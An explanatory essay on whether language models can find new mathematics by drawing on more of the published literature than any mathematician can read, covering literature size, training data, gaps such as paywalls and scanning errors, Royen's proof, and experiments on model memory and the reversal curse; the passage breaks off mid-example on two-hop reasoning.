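# Whether large language models can exploit the breadth of the mathematical literature that no human mathematician can read

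## The argument from breadth and what it would take to be true

Mathematicians publish their proofs in papers, most of which build on earlier ones. Large language models get their abilities from training on an enormous quantity of text, including mathematical papers. According to the argument from breadth, models can find new mathematics because they have taken in far more of the literature than any person can read.

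Language models now prove theorems that nobody had proved before, but it is disputed whether their breadth is the reason. A model might find a proof because it knows so much of the literature. It could also succeed by reasoning well, by making thousands of attempts, or because few people had tried the problem. If breadth is the main reason, future gains should be largest on problems that need results from distant or obscure parts of the literature, and should shrink once models have searched the existing literature for such proofs.

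### How much there is to read, and how much people read

By the end of the nineteenth century, according to *Digital Mathematics Libraries* (2010), mathematicians had begun to feel that nobody could keep track of the published discoveries. The first journal made up entirely of reviews of other people's papers had started in Berlin in 1868.

Two databases now do that journal's job. zbMATH Open, which the European Mathematical Society helps to run, held around 5 million entries by some 1.2 million authors at the start of 2025, as Schlitzer (2025), in *zbMATH Open*, reported. Its American counterpart, MathSciNet, had 3.5 million items in January 2018 according to Library Journal's *The Unique Value of MathSciNet®*, and 4.33 million in May 2024 according to the East China Jiaotong University Library. That works out at roughly 130,000 new items a year. (The two databases cover much the same ground,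 so their totals shouldn't be added.)

New papers are also appearing faster. Edward Dunne runs Mathematical Reviews, the division of the American Mathematical Society that produces MathSciNet. He said in a 2026 interview with Research Information, *A service for mathematicians, by mathematicians*, that the number of journal articles had grown by about 4% a year over the long run and much faster recently. arXiv, the server where mathematicians post papers before journals accept them, received 24,176 mathematics papers in 2012. Its *Article statistics for 2024* lists 43,442, plus 8,634 that authors filed mainly under another subject. *Authors and titles for December 2025* lists 5,171 entries, about 15% more than in December 2024, though one month is weak evidence of a trend.

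Some of this literature is not worth reading. Hulek and Teschke, in *How do mathematicians publish?* (2023), attribute part of the steep rise after 2010 to predatory publishers, which print nearly anything for a fee. But they also note that mathematicians cite old papers for an unusually long time compared with other scientists. A theorem from 1961 is still true, so old papers remain useful in mathematics in a way that they don't in, say, molecular biology.

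In *How to Read a Research Paper* (2020), the mathematician Matt Baker describes three speeds of reading. On most days Baker gives at least one new paper a "speed read" of about fifteen minutes, mainly of its introduction. About once a week he does a "substantial skim", which covers all the definitions and statements and some of the proofs. Once every month or two he does a "deep dive", which aims at full understanding. US scientists and social scientists surveyed in 2012 estimated that they read 264 articles a year, at just over half an hour each, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Reading Fewer Papers for First Time in 35 Years*. The following estimates of the share of the literature one person could read assume a 40-year career with 250 speed reads and 50 skims a year.

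| Kind of reading | Papers a year | Papers in 40 years | Share of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep dive | 6–12 | 240–480 | 0.005–0.01% |
| Substantial skim | about 50 | about 2,000 | 0.04% |
| Speed read | about 250 | about 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Survey average, 2012 | 264 | 10,560 | 0.2% |

These estimates are rough, because Baker is one person and read deeply more often when younger, and the survey covered many fields besides mathematics. But even if the estimate for deep reading is ten times too low, the true share is only a tenth of a percent. Reading one year's additions to MathSciNet, at half an hour each, would take about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work. Tenopir and King, who ran the long series of surveys behind the 2012 figure, suggested in 2008 that scientists' reading time might be near its ceiling.

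Five million is arguably the wrong denominator, since a number theorist can ignore most of operations research. The standard classification of mathematics has 63 main areas. If they were all the same size, each would hold about 80,000 items, and someone who spent the survey's 10,560 readings in one area would cover about an eighth of it and none of the other 62. *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics* (Agustín-Aquino, 2026) found that, in a sample of 401 MathSciNet author profiles, half had published in only one area and 70% in at most two. These figures somewhat overstate specialisation, because a third of the sample had written just one paper. Among authors with more than one, 59% had kept to one or two areas, and the share working in four or more had grown since 2005.

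In *Information seeking behaviors, attitudes, and choices of academic mathematicians*, Gordon, Cameron and colleagues (2020) surveyed 112 mathematics students and faculty at four Canadian universities, and only 12.5% reported that they were successfully keeping up to date.

Mathematicians read the literature collectively, so none of them needs to read all of it. They ask colleagues, referee papers, go to conferences and use search engines, and can often learn a fact they have missed by sending one email. A model should therefore be compared with a well-connected community, and the argument from breadth requires gaps in what mathematicians pass on to each other as well as limits on what each one knows. Some evidence suggests that such gaps exist. Hulek and Teschke measured how many co-authorship links separate the people who cite a paper from the person who wrote it. The median was 3, while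 two mathematicians picked from the main network are typically 5 links apart. Part of this closeness has other causes, since people in one field both cite and write with each other, and a paper with several authors has several chances at a short path. Still, the result is consistent with news of theorems spreading through acquaintances and reaching distant fields late or never.

### The two routes by which a model meets the literature

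The first route is training. Software cuts text into short pieces called tokens and has the model predict each one from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Training covers trillions of tokens, after which the weights stay fixed. The model retains whatever it has learned of a given lemma as small changes in the same weights that hold everything else it has learned, not in a separate copy of the paper.

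The second route is search at run time. While working on a problem, the model writes a query, a search engine returns documents, and their text is added to the model's input. This gives the model the documents' exact wording and access to papers published after its training ended. But its weights don't change, so it starts the next session without those papers.

Searching the literature requires some suspicion of what to look for. If coding theorists have proved the lemma that a number theorist wants, but in their own vocabulary, the number theorist's search terms may never find it. By contrast, a connection that a model learned in training can appear without a query in its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. So the distinctive part of the argument from breadth depends mostly on training, either alone or as the source of a hunch that search then confirms.

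### The premises

The argument packs together five claims, and each of them could fail by itself:

1. The literature holds unused connections: results or techniques that would settle an open question if someone put them together, which nobody has done.
2. Models have access to the relevant papers, through training or through search.
3. While working on a problem, a model can recall the relevant parts without anyone pointing to them.
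4. It can combine those parts into a correct proof.
5. The outcome is new, and worth having.

Premise 1 is about mathematics, and its truth doesn't depend on language models. If conferences and correspondence already spread ideas well, few connections remain unused and breadth adds little. Premise 2 is less certain than it sounds, because it depends on what authors publish and what publishers allow, and the published record has gaps. Premise 3 requires more than storage. Five million items make about 12.5 trillion pairs, nearly all of them useless, so a model has to find the right pair without checking the rest.

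As for premise 4, theorems from different fields seldom fit together without changes. One theorem may need a finite object where the other supplies an infinite one, or a bound may be slightly too weak, and fixing the mismatch can be most of the work. Premise 5 is needed because novelty alone is easy to achieve. Joining any two known theorems with "and" produces a third that may never have appeared in print.

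A weaker claim is that a model can find the answer to an open question when the complete answer is already in print but people have lost sight of it. This claim depends almost entirely on premises 2 and 3. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a report on research done with OpenAI's model of that year, describes the model in this sense as a way into "the collective breadth of the mathematical literature". The full argument from breadth also covers new theorems, so evidence for the weaker claim only partly supports it.

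Even a proof that satisfies all five premises doesn't show that the model succeeded because of its breadth. Breadth explains the success only if a model with the same reasoning ability and narrower training would have failed. To test this cleanly, someone would have to train two frontier models, one of them on a single field, and compare them. That would be prohibitively expensive, so people have to rely on indirect evidence: how far apart the proof's ingredients were, how obscure they were, whether specialists in the problem already knew them, and how many attempts the model needed.

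### Retrieval, recombination and new ideas

Judging those signs requires some way of sorting what models produce. Retrieval means producing a result that is already in the literature, from the weights or by searching. Take the question of how many ways there are to cut a convex polygon into triangles with diagonals that don't cross. For a square the answer is 2, for a pentagon 5, for a hexagon 14. For a polygon with $n+2$ sides it is

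$$\frac{1}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n},$$

a formula that Euler wrote down in 1751. A model that answers with this formula has retrieved it. The person asking may be delighted, and may have spent a month failing to find it, but mathematics as a whole has gained nothing that it lacked.

Recombination means proving something new by joining known results or techniques, often from different fields. A small, familiar example is a proof of Fermat's little theorem, which states that a prime $p$ divides $a^p - a$ for every whole number $a$. If each of $p$ beads in a circle is given one of $a$ colours, there are $a^p$ possible colourings, of which $a$ use a single colour. Because $p$ is prime, rotating any other colouring one bead at a time produces exactly $p$ different colourings before the pattern repeats. The $a^p - a$ mixed colourings therefore split into families of size $p$, so $p$ divides their number.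 The theorem is about primes, but the proof uses counting and rotation, and a person could know both thoroughly without ever having thought about primes in this way.

A new idea is a step that experts cannot trace to existing work. The usual example is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument of 1891, which shows that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any such list, Cantor builds a new sequence by changing the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on. The new sequence differs from every listed one in at least one place, so it is not on the list. Paul du Bois-Reymond had used a similar diagonal device in the 1870s to build a function that outgrows every function on a given list, although Cantor's argument looks as if it had no precedent. Whether Cantor's step counts as new therefore depends on how close a precedent must be to disqualify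 it, which is a matter of degree and judgement.

The last two categories are the hardest to tell apart. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) makes a useful distinction between two kinds of what it calls the bridging of distant domains. In the first, both fields already have quantities that people know how to compute, and the discovery is that these quantities are related. Its example is work by Davies and colleagues, who in 2021 trained a neural network (not a language model) on data about knots and found a strong correlation between algebraic and geometric measurements that nobody had thought to compare. In the second, neither field has anything ready to connect, and someone has to invent the machinery to link them. The paper argues that a model trained on many fields escapes the limits of a single lifetime's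 specialisation, but that this helps more with spotting a candidate connection than with building one from scratch. That seems right, because reading more widely provides more existing quantities to compare, while it is less clear why it would help anyone invent new machinery.

### From Swanson's fish oil to Patel's question

The idea that libraries contain discoveries nobody has made predates language models. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, named it in his 1986 paper *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. The term describes knowledge that exists in pieces that are all in print but that no one has put together.

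Swanson's test case was Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels clamp shut and leave the fingers white and painfully cold. One body of papers reported that these patients tended to have thick blood and platelets that clump too readily. Another, which had almost no citations in common with the first, reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less prone to clump. Swanson was the first to write that fish oil might help with Raynaud's, and a small clinical trial in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in the cold for patients with the primary form, though not for those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

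The pattern is usually written A-B-C. One literature links A (fish oil) to B (the state of the blood), another links B to C (Raynaud's), and someone who reads both can propose the missing link from A to C. In medicine that link is only a hypothesis, since two tendencies don't necessarily imply a third. Mathematics should suit the pattern better, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, with no trial needed. The difficulty is recognizing that B is the same in both literatures. The word "platelet" will appear in both medical papers, but two fields of mathematics may study the same object for decades under different names and notation, so a search for shared terms would not connect them.

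The idea came to mathematics slowly. *Developing a 21st Century Global Library for Mathematics Research* (2014), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, proposed a digital library where people could search directly for theorems, functions and other objects. Existing indexes dealt mainly with papers. The committee thought that exploring these objects could uncover "currently under-explored connections in mathematics". This is premise 1, with machine learning and volunteer editors in the role later given to language models.

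Word embeddings came next. A program called Word2Vec assigns each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2018 the mathematician and physicist Yang-Hui He, with Vishnu Jejjala and Brent Nelson, trained it on the titles of papers in five physics and mathematical physics sections of arXiv. They were studying vocabulary and did not prove any theorems. The resulting numbers captured enough of each field's wording to distinguish formal theory from more experiment-minded work with about 87% accuracy.

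Seven years later, in *Mathematics*, an essay for a Dutch mathematical journal, He (2025) stated the argument from breadth perhaps more boldly than anyone else. He divides the uses of AI in mathematics into three. "Bottom-up" work builds formal proofs from axioms, and "top-down" work looks for patterns in data and turns them into conjectures. The third, "meta-mathematics", relies solely on a language model having seen "(essentially all of) the mathematical literature". He admits it's odd that this should help at all, since mathematics demands rigour and language models work by statistics, and he dismisses the early Word2Vec studies as rather naïve. But he thinks a system that has in some sense read all of contemporary mathematics, and that anyone can query, is "a force to be reckoned with".

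In the Scientific American interview *Can AI make mathematics more human?*, He compared AI to the ultimate mathematical library. A colleague had a highly technical question about the monster group, an enormous and exceptional structure in algebra, and experts couldn't answer it offhand. With a language model, they found the answer in a theorem deep inside an old treatise. He believes that ordinary search tools would never have found it, and concludes that no mathematical work is lost any more. This is an example of retrieval, as are most of the reports He mentions in the essay, in which a chatbot led mathematicians to useful papers they hadn't known. These examples give some support to premises 2 and 3, but premise 4 needs other evidence.

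The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had already raised this point, first putting it to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in 2023. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post by the economist Alex Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the challenge. Patel said that models have more or less the whole corpus of human knowledge memorised, and asked why they haven't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that even a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice that one thing causes a symptom, that something else causes it too, and that a cure follows. This is the same A-B-C reasoning that Swanson used to show the promise of combining literatures, but Patel uses it as an objection. He grants that models have access to the literature and can recall most of it, so the lack of discoveries would have to mean either that they fail to combine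 what they recall or that there are too few connections to find.

In 2023 Tabarrok quipped that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 Tabarrok found that less clear, and Patel reported having heard no good answers. The quip has held up better than Tabarrok expected, at least in mathematics, where models have since produced new proofs when asked. Patel's question, however, compares models with a person of ordinary ability who had memorised everything, and assumes that this person would find connections all over the place. The new proofs don't settle whether that is true, and no such person has ever existed to test it.

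## What the published record contains and how much of it reaches a model

Patel assumed that models hold more or less the whole corpus of human knowledge, and He wrote that they have seen essentially all of the mathematical literature. Nobody outside the leading AI companies can check this for the strongest models, because the companies don't publish their training data. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) that the training data of three well-known mathematical models (Google's Minerva, DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5-Math) isn't public either. The best evidence comes from open models, whose makers release the training text along with the model. A rich company probably collects more text than these makers do, but it has to start from the same papers.

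### What goes into a training set

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, describes the training data in unusual detail. The institute gathered a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, three parts of which matter for mathematics: arXiv papers in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for formulas; mathematical web pages; and academic PDFs from every field. The arXiv papers cover physics and computer science as well as mathematics, and stop in April 2023. The model trained on them about 2.4 times on average, and they still made up only 0.86% of the training text.

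Other open collections are more specialised. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Paster and colleagues, 2023) describes Proof-Pile-2, a collection used to train a language model for mathematics. *MathPile* (2023) describes a smaller collection that includes 3,979 textbooks.

| Collection | Described in or by | Contents | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Pile-2 | Azerbayev and colleagues | arXiv papers; web pages; code | 29; 15; 11 |
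| MathPile | *MathPile* | mostly arXiv papers | 9.5 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | web pages | 133 |
| Olmo 3 pool | *Olmo 3* | arXiv papers; mathematical web pages; academic PDFs in all fields | 21.4; 34.1; 972 |

The largest of the purely mathematical sets contains little research for its size. Its most common sources are forums, question-and-answer sites and teaching material, and a classifier selected its pages for content suited to middle and high schools. MathOverflow, where research mathematicians ask each other questions, supplies 1.3% of its documents.

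The main obstacles to training on the rest of the literature are getting copies and making them legible, not its volume. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that Google trained Minerva on 1.2 million arXiv papers that took up 58 gigabytes, or about 48 kilobytes each. At that length, the 5 million items in zbMATH would come to 240 gigabytes, or very roughly 80 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the Olmo 3 pool. The real total would be somewhat larger, since books are longer than papers. A company with clean copies of everything could easily train on it.

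### What is missing or damaged

arXiv is the cleanest source, because most authors upload the files in which they typed their formulas. But the roughly 52,000 mathematics papers it lists for 2024 equal only about 40% of the items that MathSciNet adds in a year, and some of them never reach a journal. arXiv opened in 1991, so most older work is in journals and books, often behind a paywall. The Allen Institute's crawler collected 238 million academic PDFs without bypassing paywalls. It could pick up theses that universities post openly, but many older theses exist only on paper or as scans.

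Some developers also filter out text that isn't in English. The Allen Institute dropped PDFs in other languages, and *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, kept papers from one large academic collection only if they were mostly English. Much of the mathematics of the last two centuries is in French, German or Russian, and only part of it has been translated. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) did include web text in fifteen other languages, but web text can't replace old journals.

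Papers included in training data can be incomplete. For Minerva, Google cut everything after the heading of an appendix or bibliography, and also left out papers longer than 75,000 tokens. Authors often put technical lemmas in appendices, and some of the most important proofs are very long. The K2-V2 team removed figures and reference lists from arXiv papers, so the text no longer identifies the source of a step that rests on "Theorem 3 of [17]". *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) includes only openly licensed text, so it has the abstracts of all arXiv papers but the full text of only some. Training a model on that collection alone would expose it to many theorems without their proofs.

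Software also misreads formulas in web pages and scans. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that the usual tools for extracting text from web pages often strip or corrupt equations. They had GPT-5.1 score how well four datasets preserved the formulas on 100 pages, and their own dataset scored 2.55 out of 3, while three earlier ones scored between 1.85 and 2.31.

In scanned books the errors are small and easy to miss. The problems in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) came from scans, and the software confused the letter l with the digit 1, put subscripts in the wrong place and swapped commas for decimal points. On a test of formulas in old mathematical scans, eight of the nine systems that Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, compared scored between 81% and 91%, and the ninth 72%. That sounds good until one considers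 a whole proof. If a system reads each formula correctly 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all of a proof's 20 formulas right only 12% of the time. (Errors probably cluster on bad pages, so the real figure should be higher.)

A few garbled copies of a famous theorem do little harm, because it appears in thousands of documents. But if a lemma appears only in one scanned paper from 1958 and the scan is garbled, a model has no correct copy to learn from. If models can benefit from reading more widely than any mathematician, they should benefit most from obscure results like this one.

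### What mathematicians know but don't print

Even a clean copy of every paper would leave out much of what mathematicians know, if William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* is right. Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, found as a graduate student that specialists freely used facts that might have no written source. When he doubted one, he could ask, and somebody would explain it or send him to a person who could. In his account, the community held the knowledge, and the documents that supported it "were not really primary".

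He also says that two specialists can often explain a proof to each other in minutes, using gestures and sketches, while a talk on it takes an hour. The paper runs to 15 or 20 pages and takes a specialist hours or days to read, because the writer has translated ideas into symbols and the reader has to translate them back. Mathematicians also have more and better pictures in their heads than in their papers. A model trained on the papers therefore gets the steps of a proof but less of the thinking that led to them.

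Thurston's first subject was foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He proved a series of strong theorems and published the most important in the conventional style. Within a few years people were leaving the field, and he thought that by 1994 few mathematicians understood the state it had reached. He blamed this partly on papers that relied on background he had never written down. For his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he tried to write down his real thoughts in notes that went to about 1,200 people. Readers told him that the notes were inspiring but that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

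Thurston had a stake in the matter because he was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) warns that people often quote his essay without this context. Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994) conceded that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but maintained that the goal is still proof in the written record. Thurston thought that documents capture more of a field's knowledge in algebra than in geometry. If so, a model that learns from text should be at less of a disadvantage in algebra.

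The record has also changed since Thurston wrote in 1994, because mathematicians now explain folklore on blogs, in online lecture notes and on MathOverflow. Nemotron-CC-Math alone includes 1.3 million MathOverflow documents. A model may therefore have been trained on more informal mathematics than any library held in 1994, though nobody has measured what share of all informal mathematics this is.

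The absence of failed attempts is a worse gap. Thurston complained that mathematicians get credit for theorems, and a failed attempt earns none. Someone who spends a year finding out that a method can't work usually has nothing to publish, so someone else may spend another year on the same method. The reason for the failure is lost too, though it might have ruled out a whole family of similar methods. The papers a model is trained on therefore mostly describe approaches that worked.

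### Errors in print

Some published mathematics is wrong. Thurston found published theorems that people in the field generally knew to be false, and others whose proofs they knew to be incomplete. This did little harm within the field, because newcomers could ask colleagues. Outsiders are more easily misled, because a false theorem looks the same on the page as a true one, and the correction may be in a later paper or known only to specialists. Anything follows from a false statement, so a reader who trusts every printed lemma can reach a worthless conclusion even if each new step in the proof is valid.

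Recombination increases this risk because it uses results outside the community that knows which ones to distrust. A model can guard against this by proving a borrowed lemma again before using it, but that takes effort and may be impractical if the proof is fifty pages long.

### Royen's proof: unused value in the record

Against all these gaps stands the fact that printed mathematics can hold results that nobody has used or noticed. Thomas Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality is a good example. The inequality concerns a bell-curve distribution centred on a point, and any two convex shapes $K$ and $L$ that are symmetric about that point:

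$$P(K\cap L)\ \ge\ P(K)\,P(L).$$

If darts land around the centre of a target in a bell-curve pattern, the chance of hitting two convex shapes at once, each symmetric about that centre, is at least the product of the chances of hitting each one. The statistician Olive Dunn conjectured a special case in 1959 while working on confidence intervals, and the general form dates from 1972. Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) describes the decades experts then spent trying to prove it. Loren Pitt proved the two-dimensional case in 1977 and was sure that convex geometry would yield a proof of the general case. He and others produced hundreds of pages of calculations without finding one.

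Royen was a retired German statistician who had worked in the pharmaceutical industry. The idea came to him on 17 July 2014 while he was brushing his teeth, and he had a draft by the evening. The argument in Royen (2014), *A simple proof of the Gaussian correlation conjecture*, starts from a 1998 result by other mathematicians. They had shown that it is enough to prove, for bell-curve quantities $X_1,\dots,X_n$ with average zero, that

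$$P(|X_1|\le t_1,\dots,|X_n|\le t_n)\ \ge\ P(|X_1|\le t_1,\dots,|X_k|\le t_k)\;P(|X_{k+1}|\le t_{k+1},\dots,|X_n|\le t_n).$$

(If a scanner misread $k$ as $n$ in the first factor on the right, the formula would state only that a probability is at least itself times another probability, which is trivial.)

The proof then goes as follows:

1. Replace each $X_i$ by its square. The squares follow a multivariate gamma distribution, a family that Royen had studied for years.
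2. Multiply the correlations between the first $k$ quantities and the rest by a number $\tau$. At $\tau=0$ the two groups are independent and the joint probability equals the right-hand side. At $\tau=1$ it equals the left-hand side. So it is enough to show that the probability never falls as $\tau$ rises.
3. Apply the Laplace transform, a standard operation that turns the complicated gamma density into a power of a determinant. The rate of change in $\tau$ becomes a sum of terms with non-negative coefficients.
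4. Recognise each term as the transform of a derivative of another gamma density. Converting back gives a rate of change that is never negative.

Royen took the formulas for these densities from his own papers of 1995 and 2007, so all the main ingredients were in print seven years before anyone combined them. Pitt told Quanta Magazine that Royen had the formulas for the trick, "and I didn't have the formulas".

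The finished proof then went largely unnoticed. Royen typed it in Microsoft Word, posted it on arXiv and published it in the *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*, a journal that most experts didn't know and that listed him as an editor. Bo'az Klartag, an expert in convex geometry, received it in 2015 in a batch of three claimed proofs, found a mistake in one and set the others aside. Such caution was reasonable, since the first version of an earlier attempt on arXiv contained a fundamental error, as Latała and Matlak (2015) mention in *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality*. Their paper reorganised Royen's argument and filled in details, and news of the proof began to spread. Even so, a statistician working 65 miles from Royen's old university didn't hear of it until July 2016.

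*it's in the literature*, a post on the blog Back of Mind, presents the case as an illustration of how language models get their mathematical results. On this view, the proof was already implicit in the literature, but no one who cared about the problem knew the formulas. Thurston's remark that mathematicians follow fads and leave the field unevenly covered suggests that there are other such gaps.

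The case is good evidence for premise 1, but weaker evidence that breadth leads to the connection. Royen was a specialist who knew one family of distributions extremely well, and he still had to see that the more general statement was easier to prove. It may even have helped that he hadn't thought much about the inequality before, and so hadn't spent years on convex geometry. A model that lacks the record of failed attempts might get the same benefit, though it would also repeat many failures that a specialist would have avoided. One famous case can't show how many unused connections remain. The proofs that models have since recovered from the literature give a better idea, at least for results that were already complete.

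### Which gaps have narrowed by 2026

The gap in recent papers is now the easiest to close. The arXiv papers in Olmo 3's training data stop in April 2023, but *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) uses 1.8 million arXiv papers running to January 2026. A model can search for anything newer while it works, and can also retrieve the appendices and reference lists that developers cut from training text. Search doesn't help with a paper that nobody has scanned, and for a paywalled article it may return only the abstract.

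Software has become better at reading scanned pages. *Nougat* (2023) introduced an early neural system for reading academic pages. In its example from an old calculus textbook, the system misread a faint exponent $n$ as an asterisk and got stuck repeating itself on another line. Systems in 2026 score well enough to make rescanning old journals worthwhile, but not well enough that we can trust every subscript.

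Licensing deals have given AI developers access to some of the paywalled literature. In 2024, Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal to give Microsoft access to its content. Outsiders can't see which mathematics journals such deals cover, so the effect of the deals on any given model is unknown.

Formal libraries help keep errors in the literature out of a model's proofs. If a model writes its proof in Lean, Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, including an appeal to a false printed lemma, because every lemma must already be in the library or be proved by the model. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a checked proof still doesn't show that the formal statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new. Formalising a proof also requires writing out the steps that specialists normally skip,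 which records some folklore. Nothing similar has happened for failed attempts, which mathematicians still have little reason to publish.

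## Experiments on what models remember and whether they can combine it

Even when the training text includes a clean copy of a paper, the model still has to store the paper's results in its weights, recall them when they are relevant and combine them with other results. These requirements are premises 3 and 4 of the argument from breadth. Researchers have tested both mostly with trivia about people and places, because answers to such questions are easier to grade than mathematics.

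### How much the weights hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models can store by training them from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They assigned each person's birthday, university, employer and other details at random, so apart from lucky guesses, a model could answer correctly only if it had stored the fact in its weights. A birthday drawn from 67,200 possible dates carries about 16 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Models of many sizes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter (weight), so a birthday takes up about eight parameters. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small today, could hold more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together.

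The mathematical literature would also fit in a model. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that Wikipedia and the textbooks contain 20.5 billion words and under 14 billion bits, or less than one bit per word. Mathematics is presumably denser, but even at ten times that density, the literature's roughly 80 billion tokens would contain about 550 billion bits, which would require 275 billion parameters. By April 2026 the largest openly released models had 1.6 trillion.

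Too little repetition is a bigger problem than limited storage space. The 2-bit figure holds for facts that appear about 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, and capacity halved when facts appeared only 100 times. When junk text outweighed useful text by seven to one, models stored only a twentieth as much from facts that appeared 100 times. Labelling the useful text, for instance with the name of its website, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. If a developer follows the Allen Institute's recipe, a lemma from a single arXiv paper appears two or three times, in training text that is more than 99% something else.

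Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found the same dependence in real training data. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they deleted some from another model's training text and trained it again. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents. They estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well from its weights alone, and recommended search instead.

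More recent models give different results. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored in a model's weights if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. Then they asked about the same fact in fresh questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but without a chain of thought they couldn't reliably recall about 30%. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could recall only 63% of the stored obscure facts, against 85% of the stored popular ones.

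A chain of thought recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, even though the questions needed no reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two causes. First, extra computation helps by itself. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on one test still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Second, writing down related facts made the model more likely to answer correctly, and this accounted for most of the benefit. When the model had invented some of those facts, it was more likely to answer wrongly. A model working on a proof may similarly recall an obscure lemma by first listing neighbouring theorems, but a made-up theorem in the list may cause an error.

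Wikipedia facts are an easy case, though, because other websites copy them. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, some about computer scientists. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. Across 100 open models, this kind of knowledge grew with parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li contrasts this with reasoning, where models of a given size keep improving. A typical specialised lemma is probably closer in obscurity to Li's little-cited researchers than to a Wikipedia article, so a model will often have to search for it or prove it afresh.

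### The reversal curse

Recall also depends on the order of the words in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on 30 invented facts, with 30 wordings of each, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Asked in the training order, the model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but it gave the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. GPT-4 showed a milder effect with real people, naming a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could easily reverse a sentence that was in the prompt.

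In mathematics, the reversal a prover needs is from a desired conclusion back to a theorem that proves it. This doesn't mean reversing the theorem itself, since "A implies B" doesn't give "B implies A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that swapping two terms isn't always a valid reversal. For example, the four colour theorem states that every map in the plane can be coloured with four colours so that neighbours differ. Someone who wants such a colouring has to ask which conditions guarantee one. Famous theorems appear in the training text many times in both orders, but a lemma that appears once is there only in the author's order.

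Work from 2026 suggests that the reversal curse is real but less serious than it looked. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which training on both orders nearly closed the gap, so the problem seems to be word order rather than a failure to grasp inverse relations. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. Even so, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models whose training overcame the curse store the forward and backward versions of a fact as separate entries.

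In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. A chain of thought cut the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder. So when working on a proof, a model that can't produce the right theorem from its conclusion may still recognise it in a list of candidates.

### Joining two facts

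A two-hop question needs two facts, where the answer to the first is the subject of the second. Take the Petersen graph, a well-known network of 10 points and 15 lines:

1. Its symmetries form the group $S_5$, which consists of all the ways to rearrange five objects.
2. $S_5$ has seven conjugacy classes. These are types of rearrangement, one for each way of writing 5 as a sum of positive whole numbers (5, 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1).

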